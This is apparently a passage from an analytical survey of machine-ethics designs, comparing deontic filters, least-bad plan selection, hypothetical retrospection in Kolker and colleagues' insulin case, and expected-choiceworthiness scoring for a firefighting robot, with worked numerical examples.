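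The divine command version that forbids high speeds everywhere and normal speeds near heavy pedestrian traffic has the same price on each of the three test routes as the virtue version whose exemplar drives at normal speed in light pedestrian traffic and slowly in heavy traffic. The prices range from 21 to 28 percent. The virtue version is stricter, because it rules out driving slowly in light traffic, which breaks no divine command. This doesn't affect the price, since a car trying to save time has no reason to drive slowly there. Two modules can therefore look identical after maximizing even though one is stricter.

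Keeping the filter separate from the ranking also seems to help programmers. In a small study, Svegliato and colleagues asked seven planning and robotics experts to enforce the same moral requirements in two ways, by changing the car's reward function and by defining an ethical framework. With the framework, every policy met the requirements and was optimal for the task, and the work took 24 minutes on average. With changed rewards, most policies failed to meet the requirements, were not optimal for the task, or both, and the work took 45 minutes on average.

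### When the filter excludes everything

A filter can exclude every option, leaving nothing to rank. Svegliato and colleagues call a system unrealizable if no policy satisfies its moral principle. The optimization problem then has no solution, and they advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications of the system and perhaps adjust its model or ethical framework. They also suggest handling disagreements between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy several moral principles at once. This makes an empty permitted set more likely, because each added principle can rule out more policies but cannot restore any.

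Baum and colleagues recognize that equally ranked principles might have no permitted option in common. If the robot must never stop operating, they say, designers should choose principles so that equally ranked ones always share a permitted option. They also mention a more lenient filter, which permits any option that at least one of the highest-ranked applicable principles permits.

Louise Dennis and her coauthors have worked on systems that choose the least bad option instead. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that such a system will inevitably have to decide at times whether to obey a rule. Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, give a rule for comparing plans by the ethical concerns they violate. A plan that violates a concern is worse than one that violates none. If both plans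 violate concerns, the program sets aside the violations they share and compares the most serious that remain. If these are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

In her example, an aircraft has three options. Turning left damages the aircraft and airport hardware, turning right damages the aircraft and risks hitting people, and continuing risks a collision with a manned aircraft. Every option violates at least one concern, and the aircraft turns left.

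Suppose all three of the delivery robot's options now break rules. Crossing the garden breaks one serious rule, going by road breaks one minor rule, and waiting breaks two other minor rules. If the utilities are still 10, 6 and 2, the methods give four different results.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ethically compliant system, with every rule as a constraint | no solution |
| Deontic filter, serious rule ranked highest | B, by road |
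| Lenient deontic filter, all rules ranked equally | A, across the garden |
| Juno's default | C, wait |
| Dennis's comparison of violations | B, by road |

The lenient filter chooses the garden because each option is permitted by some rule, so the choice depends on utility. The ranked filter chooses the road because it ignores the minor rules once the serious one applies. Juno does nothing by default whenever its ethical reasoner permits no action. Dennis and colleagues can therefore guarantee that every action Juno takes, except doing nothing, is permissible. Under Kim and colleagues' formula, if every plan fails the first two tests, they all pass the utilitarian test because no plan is left to compare them with. None of them is ethical, since each still fails another test.

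Learning that no solution exists is useful when a developer is testing a system before deployment, but much less useful in an aircraft that is already moving, where failing to choose also has consequences. Choosing the least bad plan avoids this problem by turning prohibitions into a ranking, but the chosen plan is still forbidden. The system should record both that the plan was the least bad and that it was forbidden. Otherwise the plan will appear in the log as permitted, even though the module found a moral dilemma in the strict sense. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports a proof from earlier work that preserves this distinction. It shows that an agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, and that it then chooses the "least unethical" one.

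According to the slides, the comparison rule may not always find a least bad plan. Suppose the first plan violates two serious concerns, the second violates one of the same serious concerns plus three minor ones, and the third violates three other serious concerns. The first is worse than the second because, once their shared violation is removed, only the first has a serious violation left. The second is worse than the third, by four violations to three. But the third is worse than the first, by three to two. A designer could avoid this circle by counting violations at each level of seriousness, starting with the most serious, which would make the second plan the least bad.

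### Dead ends created by earlier choices

A system's earlier actions sometimes leave it with no good option. Dennis and colleagues study a "consequence engine" that simulates each action and scores the outcomes, for example 10 for falling into a hole, 4 for a collision and 0 for staying safe. It keeps the actions with the lowest total for humans, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal. The engine removes an action only if another scores better, so at least one always remains, even when every option is bad.

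Dennis and colleagues tested the engine on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the center, a robot and two simulated humans. They verified that the engine selects an action that leaves a human in the hole only if every other action does too. Even so, the second human fell in with a probability of about 0.72. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which put the hole between it and that human. When the human came into danger, the robot had no safe path to reach him. The engine considers one action at a time, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot foresee that an action will lead to a state with only unethical options. Svegliato and colleagues criticize this kind of filter as myopic and propose judging whole policies instead.

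Another example in Dennis's slides is a smart home that would not evacuate people during a fire at night. Its double-effect module permits an action only if the values of its consequences have a positive total. Turning on the lights has a value of −1, and at night the home's model gives being able to see a value of 0, so the total is −1 and the module forbids it. People can leave the house only if they can see, so attempting an evacuation in the dark has no benefit, and the module forbids that too. Because this filter evaluates each action separately, the benefit of evacuating does not count toward turning on the lights. If being able to see were worth 2, the home could turn on the lights and then evacuate people.

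### Passing a filter is not a vote

An option passes a filter if no rule excludes it, even if there is no reason to choose it. Dennis and colleagues point out that Juno's Kantian reasoner can only veto options. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits every action, so on its own it is as likely to evacuate the house needlessly as to turn on the lights.

Counting permissions as votes makes this mistake. In the original garden example, a utilitarian module that considers every option permits only A, and the rule permits B and C. Each option gets one vote, so waiting ties with the other two, even though the utilitarian module ranks it last and the rule gives no reason to prefer it to going by road. If the designer splits the rule into two, one about private gardens and one about other people's land, B and C get two votes each and A gets one. Waiting now ties for first place, ahead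 of A, because of how the designer wrote the rules. If the two rules are used as filters instead, they exclude only A, as the original rule did, and don't affect how B and C are ranked.

Baum and colleagues treat permissions as support for an option when the robot is uncertain about the world. The filter needs full information, and a robot may not know, for example, how urgent a request is. For each possible state of the world, every principle that applies adds support to the options it permits, equal to the state's probability multiplied by the principle's weight. The robot adds this support to expected utility and takes the option with the highest sum. An option with support of 18 and expected utility of 3 therefore beats one with 10 of each, by 21 to 20.

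Adding 3 to every option that a rule permits ranks the options the same way as subtracting 3 from every option it forbids. The support can therefore work as a penalty for breaking rules, as long as nobody reads the total as a measure of how strongly morality favors an option.

This method no longer guarantees that the robot will obey a prohibition. Suppose the garden rule adds 3 to B and C, and another principle gives A just enough support to keep it under consideration. The totals are then about 10, 9 and 5, so the robot chooses A and crosses the garden. To prevent this, the rule would need a weight above 4, the difference in utility between A and B. Baum and colleagues accept this for many uses but think that dangerous systems, such as autonomous weapons, need a filter that utility can never override, even if the system sometimes has to stop.

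## The lost insulin case: a utility and a duty compared pair by pair

Baum and colleagues can add a rule's support to expected utility only after someone has decided how many units of utility the rule is worth. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, avoid that decision. Each theory module in their system keeps its own kind of value. A utilitarian module uses real numbers, and a module for a duty uses true and false. The system converts both into attacks between arguments for rival policies, so it never adds a number to a truth value.

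The main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. Jules Coleman discussed the case in 1992, and Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon later adapted it for machine ethics.

### Judging a decision from its possible outcomes

The method, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, is his suggestion for judging a decision by imagining how it would look from the end of each of its major foreseeable outcomes. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned it into a program, Machine Ethics Hypothetical Retrospection (MEHR), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*.

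In one of Hansson's examples, someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she can still defend her choice, since she had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has no such defence for missing the chance of a holiday. Kolker and colleagues call this "negative retrospection". They avoid the word "regret" because, as Hansson points out, people also regret things they could not have known were wrong.

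MEHR creates an argument for each possible outcome of each action. The argument claims that it was acceptable to perform the action, given that it led to this outcome with this probability. An argument for one action attacks an argument for another if the answer to two critical questions is yes:

1. Did the attacked outcome violate a moral principle that the attacking outcome did not?
2. Was the attacked action more likely to violate that principle than the attacking action?

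The second question protects the person who loses the coin toss. For a utilitarian module, the two questions are whether the attacking outcome has greater utility and whether its action had greater expected utility. For every theory, the program checks both questions on every pair of outcomes from different actions, in both directions.

An attack is a comparative verdict, like "the doctor ought to send medicine rather than do nothing", but it compares two outcomes as well as two actions. Any module that can determine which of two outcomes is better, and which of two actions was better in prospect, can produce attacks. It does not need a threshold for what is permitted or a common unit with other modules.

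### The Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process

In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the method from single actions to policies. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices under uncertainty. It has states, actions, and the probability of each state an action might lead to. They add moral theories with a priority order and call the result a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process.

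Each theory uses a "moral consideration", which specifies the kind of value the theory uses, how to assign a value to each step, how to combine the values of uncertain future steps, and which values are better. For utility, the values are real numbers, and the module combines them by calculating their expected value. For the rule against stealing, the value is true if the rule is broken and false if it is kept, and false is better. The module combines these values with "or", so a policy's value is true if there is any chance that it will break the rule.

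This makes the duty absolute in a strong sense. A policy with a 1 percent chance of theft and one that makes theft certain both have the value true, so neither can attack the other for breaking the rule. The 2023 version of MEHR instead compared the probabilities of breaking the rule. In that paper, Kolker and colleagues report Hansson's view that forbidding every action that might violate a duty would be too restrictive.

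A history is one way that events could unfold under a policy. Let W(h) be the value of history h by a given theory, and Q(π) the expected value of policy π by the same theory. The argument for π from history h attacks the argument for π′ from history h′ if

W(h) ≻ W(h′) and Q(π) ≻ Q(π′),

where ≻ means "is better than" by that theory. The system then calculates the non-acceptability of each policy:

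N(π) = Σ P(h) · |X(π, h)|.

The sum covers every history h of the policy, P(h) is the probability of that history, and X(π, h) is the set of attackers of its argument. Each attacker is a pair of a theory and an opposing argument. The system chooses a policy with the lowest non-acceptability. If every policy's non-acceptability is above zero, Kolker and colleagues call this a generalized moral dilemma. It is not a moral dilemma in the strict sense, because each module may still permit something.

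### Two hours without insulin

In the small version of the case, Hal's next delivery comes in two hours. He has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both he and Carla live, a 0.15 chance that only he dies, a 0.15 chance that only she dies, and a 0.1 chance that both die. Each death has a utility of −10.

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Rule broken |
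|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives both hours | 0.16 | 0 | no |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | no |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | no |
| Steal | both live | 0.60 | 0 | yes |
| Steal | only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | yes |
| Steal | only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | yes |
| Steal | both die | 0.10 | −20 | yes |

Kolker and colleagues give the probabilities and the expected utility of stealing, which is −5. The rest of the calculation follows from their definitions, though they don't write it out. Waiting has a 0.84 chance of death, so its expected utility is −8.4.

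Since stealing has the higher expected utility, only arguments for stealing can attack on utilitarian grounds. The outcome in which both live is better than either outcome in which Hal dies waiting, so it attacks both. The other three outcomes of stealing have utilities of −10 or −20 and attack nothing. No outcome of stealing is better than the one in which Hal waits and survives, which has a utility of 0, so nothing attacks it. The two attacked outcomes have a total probability of 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84.

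The duty produces attacks in the other direction. Waiting never breaks the rule and stealing always does, so each of the three outcomes of waiting attacks each of the four outcomes of stealing, for a total of twelve attacks. The probabilities of the attacked outcomes sum to 1.

Kolker and colleagues' published graph shows the same totals, 0.84 for waiting and 1.0 for stealing. With the theories ranked equally, the system's output is that Hal should wait.

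A maximizing utilitarian module permits only stealing and the duty permits only waiting, so their verdicts conflict before any argument attacks another. The conversion does not cause this disagreement, but it does decide which module wins, and the margin of 0.16 is the chance that Hal survives if he waits. A utilitarian who goes by expected utility thinks waiting was wrong even if Hal survives, but MEHR counts her objection only in the outcomes where he dies, because of the first critical question. If it counted her objection against every outcome of waiting, as it counts the duty against every outcome of stealing, the two policies would tie at 1.

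The graph also leaves out a policy that the model allows, waiting for an hour and then stealing the insulin if Hal is still alive. Its expected utility is −8, slightly better than waiting throughout. Utilitarian attacks cover outcomes with a probability of 0.76, and attacks from the duty cover the outcomes in which he lives long enough to steal, which have a probability of 0.4. The sum is 1.16, so including this policy wouldn't change the choice.

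### Attacked outcomes or attacking arguments?

Kolker and colleagues describe non-acceptability in words as the probability, for each moral theory, of reaching an outcome with negative retrospection. They call their formula equivalent to this description, but the formula counts every attacking argument. Three arguments attack each outcome of stealing, so the formula gives stealing a non-acceptability of 3.0. Waiting stays at 0.84 because each of its attacked outcomes has only one attacker.

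| How attacks count | Waiting | Stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per theory, as in the verbal description | 0.84 | 1.0 | wait |
| Once per attacking argument, as in the formula | 0.84 | 3.0 | wait |

The formula and the verbal description lead to the same choice here, but a small change in the list of outcomes could make them differ. Suppose the designer divides the outcome in which both live into four equally likely ones, according to how annoyed Carla is about the theft, with utilities of 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. All four are better than Hal's death, so each attacks both outcomes in which he dies waiting. The formula now gives waiting a non-acceptability of 4 × 0.84 = 3.36, compared with 3.0 for stealing, so the system recommends stealing. Nothing has changed morally except that stealing has become very slightly worse. The verbal description still gives 0.84 for waiting and 1.0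 for stealing, so Hal should wait. The verbal description is therefore the better rule, because describing Carla's annoyance in more detail should not justify a theft.

The 2023 version counts an attacked outcome only once, however many arguments attack it. Its test case is a university library system that could recommend a useful book to a student the night before a test. The system can identify the book as useful only from data on what other students borrowed, and a rule forbids this use of the data. The student has a 0.54 chance of passing with the recommendation and a 0.3 chance without it. If only passing has utility, a utilitarian module attacks one outcome of withholding the recommendation, which is that the student fails (probability 0.7). The duty attacks every outcome of recommending the book. Kolker and colleagues report an acceptability of 0.3 for withholding the recommendation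 and 0 for making it, so the system does not recommend the book.

The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this result. When the two theories attack opposite members of a pair of outcomes, it marks neither. Every outcome that attacks the student's failure is open to attack for misusing data, so these attacks would all cancel, and withholding the recommendation would have an acceptability of 1. The pseudocode would also give Hal's waiting policy a non-acceptability of zero, which would hide the dilemma. The choices would be the same in both cases, but a designer who used the scores to detect disagreement would find none.

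### What happens to the size of a utility

If a designer multiplies every utility in Hal's case by 100, the expected utilities become −840 and −500. The answers to both critical questions don't change, because they depend only on which of two values is better. The attacks and the totals therefore stay the same.

This is an advantage if the scale is arbitrary. Nobody has to say how many units of utility a theft is worth, and a designer can't make the utilitarian module more powerful by using bigger numbers. Under Baum and colleagues' method, bigger numbers would let that module outweigh a rule whose weight stayed fixed.

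But multiplying by 100 could also mean that a hundred times as much is at stake. If a hundred people shared Hal's fate and a hundred shared Carla's, the totals would still be 0.84 and 1. Even if stealing were certain to save Hal and do Carla no harm, Hal should still wait. The expected utility of stealing would rise from −5 to 0, but its non-acceptability would still be 1.

If attacks count once per theory, a single utilitarian module can at best tie with an absolute duty when one of two policies is certain to break the duty and the other never does. The duty counts against every outcome of the policy that breaks it, so that policy gets the maximum score of 1. The utilitarian module can give the other policy the same score only if it counts against every outcome of that policy. Ranking the theories equally therefore favors the duty.

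The designer can shift this balance by adding modules. Suppose she adds one that considers only Hal's welfare. It prefers stealing too, and it attacks the same two outcomes of waiting. Counted once per theory, waiting now has a non-acceptability of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and the system chooses to steal. The new module considers nothing that the utilitarian one had left out, so Hal's death simply counts twice. (The published formula would still favor waiting, by 2.52 to 3.0, so here the two ways of counting give different instructions.)

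In the library case, a small change in one utility can reverse the direction of attack. Kolker and colleagues add a 0.05 chance that the other students find out their data was used. If this discovery has a utility of −4, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.34, above the 0.30 for withholding the recommendation. With no duty in the system, recommending is then fully acceptable. At −5, the value Kolker and colleagues use, recommending has an expected utility of 0.29, which is 0.01 below withholding. That is enough for withholding to attack recommending and become fully acceptable instead.

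Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining theories is fairly simple. They warn that some theories are directly incompatible, and that combining them could lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions.

### Putting the theories in order of priority

A designer can rank the theories by priority, with ties allowed. Kolker and colleagues then block an attack if a higher-priority theory prefers the policy under attack. The table applies this rule to the two-hour example and counts attacks once per theory.

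| Priority | Waiting | Stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.84 | 1.0 | wait |
| Utility first | 0.84 | 0 | steal |
| Duty first | 0 | 1.0 | wait |

Putting utility first favours stealing and blocks the duty-based attacks on it, while putting the duty first favours waiting and blocks the utilitarian attacks. Either way, one policy has a non-acceptability of zero, so the system no longer reports a dilemma, even though the theories disagree as much as before. As with filtering before ranking, the designer has decided in advance which theory's objections will count.

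A lower-priority theory can decide between policies only when the higher-priority theory values them equally. If stealing had an expected utility of −8.39 and waiting had −8.40, a system that put utility first would choose stealing, whatever the duty required.

The 2023 paper has a similar difficulty within a single theory. To represent the idea that no number of apples is worth a holiday in Hawaii, Kolker and colleagues divide utilities into classes, and any difference in a higher class outweighs every difference in a lower one. They admit that this gives outcomes in the higher class priority however unlikely they are. Giving up one apple for an even chance of a holiday seems sensible, but giving up a lifetime's supply for a tiny chance is much harder to justify.

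A priority order also can't represent someone who is somewhat more confident in one theory than in another. To represent that degree of confidence, a system needs something like the weighted numerical votes used by the firefighting robot in the next case.

### The larger experiment

To test their planning program, Kolker and colleagues built a longer version of Hal's case. The delivery comes in 200 minutes, modeled as ten-minute steps. At each step without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying. He can wait or go to Carla's house, with a 0.2 chance of being caught, arrested and forced to wait. Once there, he can search for the insulin, leave money for it, take it or go home. A large payment has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost, and a small one 0.1. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step without her insulin, which Hal replaces after his delivery.

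The program first discards any policy if another is at least as good by every module and better by at least one. It then runs MEHR on the rest. In this experiment, one module counts only Hal's welfare (ethical egoism) and another only Carla's (altruism). A third forbids stealing absolutely, and a fourth allows it with compensation. Some runs also include a nonmoral cost.

| Modules and their ranks | Value for Hal | Value for Carla | Steals | Non-acceptability |
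|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | yes | 0.109 |
| Carla first, Hal second | −10.21 | 0 | no | 0 |
| Hal first, Carla second | −8.93 | −1.10 | yes | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | yes | 0.237 |
| Hal and stealing only with compensation, then Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | yes | 0.147 |
| Carla, with a cost budget | −18.39 | −0.77 | yes | 0 |
| Carla and no stealing equal, with a cost budget | −18.39 | −0.77 | yes | 0 |

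(In the last two rows, which have no module for Hal's welfare, the figure in his column is probably the expected cost, since it falls just within the budget of 18.5.)

Hal steals the insulin if his welfare and Carla's are ranked equally. Kolker and colleagues think this matches intuition, because Hal's life is at greater risk. If Carla's welfare ranks first, he has to wait at home, since no risk to her is permissible. Any chance of saving him is worth the risk to her if his welfare ranks first.

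Adding the absolute rule against stealing at equal rank does not stop Hal from stealing, although the same kind of rule made him wait in the two-hour example. Kolker and colleagues say only that the non-acceptability of stealing rises because more of its outcomes are indefensible. The rise is 0.237 − 0.109 = 0.128, which is also the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4), so the duty seems to count only against the outcomes in which he lives long enough to steal. Waiting is almost certain to kill him over twenty steps, so the module for his welfare counts against nearly every outcome of waiting, giving it a non-acceptability of about 1.

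If this is right, the system permits Hal to steal largely because the theft will probably fail. Suppose Hal could take the insulin at once and be certain to survive. The duty would then count against every outcome of stealing and add 1 to its non-acceptability, and Carla's risk of dying would add roughly 0.85. Waiting would still score about 1, so by the system's scoring, Hal should wait, even though stealing would save him.

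Under Kolker and colleagues' definitions, the 0.109 in the first row must come from attacks by Carla's module. They think it likely arises because stealing might not save Hal, which would lead to negative retrospection in outcomes where he steals and dies anyway. But Hal's module can attack this policy only if another policy is better for him in expectation. The third row rules that out, since a better policy for him would produce at least one attack, and nothing with lower priority could block it. The figure also matches Carla's chance of dying if Hal takes the insulin with probability 0.128 and 18 steps remain, which is 0.128 × (1 − 0.9¹⁸), or about 0.109.

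The compensation row is harder to reconcile with its label. Kolker and colleagues say that Hal leaves the maximum amount and that non-acceptability "somewhat recovers", presumably from 0.237. A large payment fails to cover the cost with probability 0.3, so the compensation rule should contribute 0.3 × 0.128, or about 0.038. Adding Carla's 0.109 gives the published 0.147. But in the label, Carla's module ranks below Hal's, so her attacks should be blocked, leaving only 0.038. The published figure appears to be for three equally ranked modules.

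Kolker and colleagues state two philosophical assumptions behind these results. The first is that a theory's values can be added up over time and combined with probabilities. The second is that a history can be judged from its endpoint alone, whereas Hansson also considers the perspectives along the way. The second assumption matters for a question they ask in their earlier paper, which is whether a system may ignore the unhappiness it causes someone if it compensates for it by the end. They leave the choice of theories to stakeholders such as owners, regulators and the people affected. They expect the time and memory the method needs to grow exponentially, and recommend it for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

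Without a budget, a program that manages a company's investments might keep donating to charity until the company was bankrupt, because each donation was morally better than stopping. Kolker and colleagues therefore limit the expected cost and give the program a goal, which here is for Hal to have insulin. Each step has a cost of 1. Of the policies within the budget, the program chooses the one that is best for Carla.

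In the last row of the table, Hal breaks an absolute rule against stealing, yet the non-acceptability is zero. The goal and the budget rule out every policy that never steals. All the remaining policies have some chance of theft, so none is better than another by the duty's standard, and the duty produces no attacks. A reader who saw only the zero could wrongly conclude that the rule permits the theft.

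## Giving every theory a numerical score: the firefighting robot

Kolker and colleagues compare a utility and a duty without a common scale. Another approach requires every theory module to return a number for every option. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) applies this approach to FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can deal with only one of two fires. The room on the left holds a large store of insulin, and many diabetics may die without it if a military blockade of the country continues. The room on the right holds an unconscious patient, who will die unless FROBO fights the fire there.

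FROBO's utilitarian module predicts that the blockade will last, so it favors saving the insulin. Its deontological module has a single rule, to fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger. The rule applies only to the room on the right.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Szabo and Modgil define an ethical theory as a function from actions to real numbers. The number t(a) is the choiceworthiness of action a according to theory t. Each theory also has a credence c(t), and the credences add up to 1. In their paper, a credence represents the share of a group that endorses the theory, though it could also be one person's confidence in it.

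The usual way to combine the scores is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC), a rule that the philosopher William MacAskill developed. It treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. The robot multiplies each theory's score by its credence, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

EC(a) = Σ c(t) · t(a).

Suppose that utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. Szabo and Modgil give the left room a score of 1 and the right room 0 under utilitarianism, and 0 and 3 under deontology. Weighted by credence, the scores total 0.6 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so FROBO goes to the right room, where the patient is.

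*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) notes that a machine that follows a single disputed theory is unlikely to judge correctly. MEC lets every theory contribute, but only if their scores share a common unit. The calculation above assumes that following the rule matters exactly three times as much as the utilitarian advantage of saving the insulin.

### Credences that depend on the context

Szabo and Modgil's contribution is to let the credences vary with the situation. People usually state their moral views about simplified scenarios where they know what each action will lead to. FROBO has little time and a small computer, so its forecast about the blockade could easily be wrong. A fuller analysis might have shown that the blockade would end soon. The rule about people in danger doesn't depend on that forecast.

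A "contextual feature" is a number above 0 and up to 1, set for each pair of an action and a theory, that adjusts the credence in that theory for that action. The feature for limited resources gives utilitarianism 0.1 for the left room and 1 for the right, and gives deontology 1 for both. One method multiplies each credence by the feature, and another takes the smaller of the two. Both then rescale the credences for each action so that they add up to 1.

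With the second method, the left room has the values min(0.1, 0.6) = 0.1 for utilitarianism and min(1, 0.4) = 0.4 for deontology, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The totals are now 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right.

FROBO goes to the right room with or without the adjustment. The adjustment would change the choice only if deontology's score for the right room were between 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 3.

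Using different credences for different actions also creates a problem, because the zero point of each theory's scale starts to matter. In ordinary MEC, adding 10 to both of deontology's scores raises both totals by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. With the adjusted credences, raising the scores to 10 and 13 gives the left room 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 and the right room 0.4 × 13 = 5.2, so FROBO now abandons the patient. Deontology still scores the right room 3 points higher, but its score for the left room gets twice the weight.

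In the framework Szabo and Modgil build on, positive scores mark good outcomes and negative scores mark bad ones, so they could reply that zero has a fixed meaning. But a rule that requires a robot to attend the right-hand room doesn't settle whether obeying it is good or merely not bad.

### An option that every theory ranks lower

The weak Pareto principle requires that if every theory scores one action above another, the combined ranking must do so too. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can violate this principle when either method adjusts the credences. In their example, the second theory is a two-level form of utilitarianism, which follows established rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. A rule about saving lives covers the right room, but no rule covers the left room, so the theory has to calculate there, and FROBO's computer is now so limited that none of its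 calculations are reliable.

| | Credence, left | Score, left | Credence, right | Score, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room by one point, but FROBO goes to the right room. If both theories maximize, each permits only the left room, so the robot does something that all its modules forbid. With the original credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the left room would total 2.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot would go left.

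Szabo and Modgil argue that this is a version of Simpson's paradox and need not be a fault. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a larger share of male than female applicants, although each department admitted women at a higher rate. More women had applied to the departments that were hard to get into. Similarly, the left room's total depends mostly on the theory that gives low scores, while the right room's total depends mostly on the theory that gives high ones.

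The analogy is weaker than it looks. Admission rates in different departments have the same unit, since each is a share of applicants. The reversal in FROBO's case occurs only if two-level utilitarianism's score for the worse room (3) is higher than act utilitarianism's score for the better one (1). If two-level utilitarianism's scores were 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, it would still rank the same room higher by the same margin, but the totals would be 1 and 0, and FROBO would go left.

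A utilitarian who isn't sure that the blockade will last can represent that doubt more simply by lowering the expected value of the insulin. This lowers the utilitarian score for the left room without giving another theory more influence. If the doubts were serious enough, utilitarianism would also rank saving the patient higher, and the theories would agree.

### Supererogation as a lower credence

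Szabo and Modgil also want the context to account for supererogation, acts that are good beyond what duty requires. Suppose people judge a simulation in which a self-driving car in a tunnel can either continue and kill three pedestrians or swerve into the wall, which will probably kill its passenger. They think the car should swerve. The real tunnel is wider, so the car could instead slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Swerving sharply is still the best option by utilitarian standards, but Szabo and Modgil think it has become supererogatory because there is now an acceptable alternative. They suggest that this should lower the credence in utilitarianism's support for swerving sharply.

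Szabo and Modgil don't work out any figures for this case, and whether their suggestion helps depends on the sign of the scores. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.5 and scores the sharp swerve 10 and the slide 8, while another theory scores both 0. The totals are 5 and 4. Cutting utilitarianism's credence for the sharp swerve to 0.2 reduces that option's total to 2, so the car slides. But utilitarian scores in such cases are often negative because they count harms. If the sharp swerve scores −10 and the slide −12, the totals start at −5 and −6, and the same cut raises the sharp swerve's total to −2. Its lead over the slide grows from 1 to 4, which is the opposite of what they intend.

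Even with positive scores, a pair of totals can't show that the sharp swerve would be admirable and the slide permissible.

### What score should the rule have?

If a rule only obliges the robot to attend the right-hand room, that room must score higher than the left-hand one, but any two numbers in that order fit the rule. Deontology's scores of 0 and 3 could equally be 0 and 300. Szabo and Modgil leave open how to assign the scores. They admit that utility functions and preference orderings can't properly represent deontological theories, because neither includes why an act is right or wrong.

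To see how much depends on the number, suppose that utilitarianism has a credence of 0.95 and scores the left room 10 and the right room 6. The rule has a credence of 0.05 and scores leaving the patient at −k and attending him at 0. The left room's total is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05k = 9.5 − 0.05k, and the right room's is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7.

| Penalty k | Left room | Right room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.7 | left |
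| 76 | 5.7 | 5.7 | tie |
| 100 | 4.5 | 5.7 | right |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | 5.7 | right |

The robot's choice changes at k = 76. It leaves the patient if the designer sets k to 75 and saves him if the designer sets it to 77, even though the rule and the credence are the same. The two theories disagree at every value of k, so the number only determines which theory the robot follows.

Scores can also hide the difference between forms of consequentialism. A maximizing module, a scalar module and a satisficing module with a threshold of 5 would all return 10 and 6. The satisficing module permits both rooms, so it does not conflict with the rule, but MEC would still count the left room's 4-point advantage against the patient.

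### Why no finite penalty is absolute

An absolute prohibition forbids an act however much good it would do. In the last example, FROBO breaks the rule whenever the utilitarian advantage of breaking it exceeds k/19, since 0.95 is 19 times 0.05. If k is 1,000, an advantage of 53 is enough, so a larger store of insulin, scoring 60 against the patient's 6, would send FROBO to the left room again. A big enough advantage can outweigh any finite k, so no finite k represents the prohibition in every choice.

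A designer can avoid this if the utilitarian scores have a limit. If no two options ever differ by more than 100, a penalty above 1,900 will always prevail at these credences. But the same penalty may be too small if the credences change. At a credence of 0.01, the rule would need a penalty above 9,900.

Finite penalties also shrink when the robot isn't certain to break the rule. If leaving the room has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient, the expected penalty is a millionth of k. By contrast, Kolker and colleagues' rule against stealing applied in full to any chance of theft.

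An infinite penalty would make the prohibition absolute, but infinity multiplied by any positive credence is still infinite. A rule with a credence of one in a billion would then outweigh every other theory whenever it applied. If choosing either room broke such a rule, both totals would be minus infinity and FROBO would have no basis for choosing. A filter that removes forbidden options before the ranking represents an absolute rule better than a very large number does. The designer then has to decide openly whether the rule should act as a veto.

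### When a low-credence theory decides

A theory that hardly anyone believes can still control decisions if its score is big enough. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an earlier version of FROBO in a burning residential building. FROBO has time for only one of two rooms. Someone has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50 percent chance they are still inside.

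Utilitarianism scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, because going left saves two people in expectation. Deontology scores the left room −10,000, since going there guarantees the death of the person FROBO can see, and the right room −1,000. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.99 and deontology 0.01. The expected choiceworthiness is

- left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

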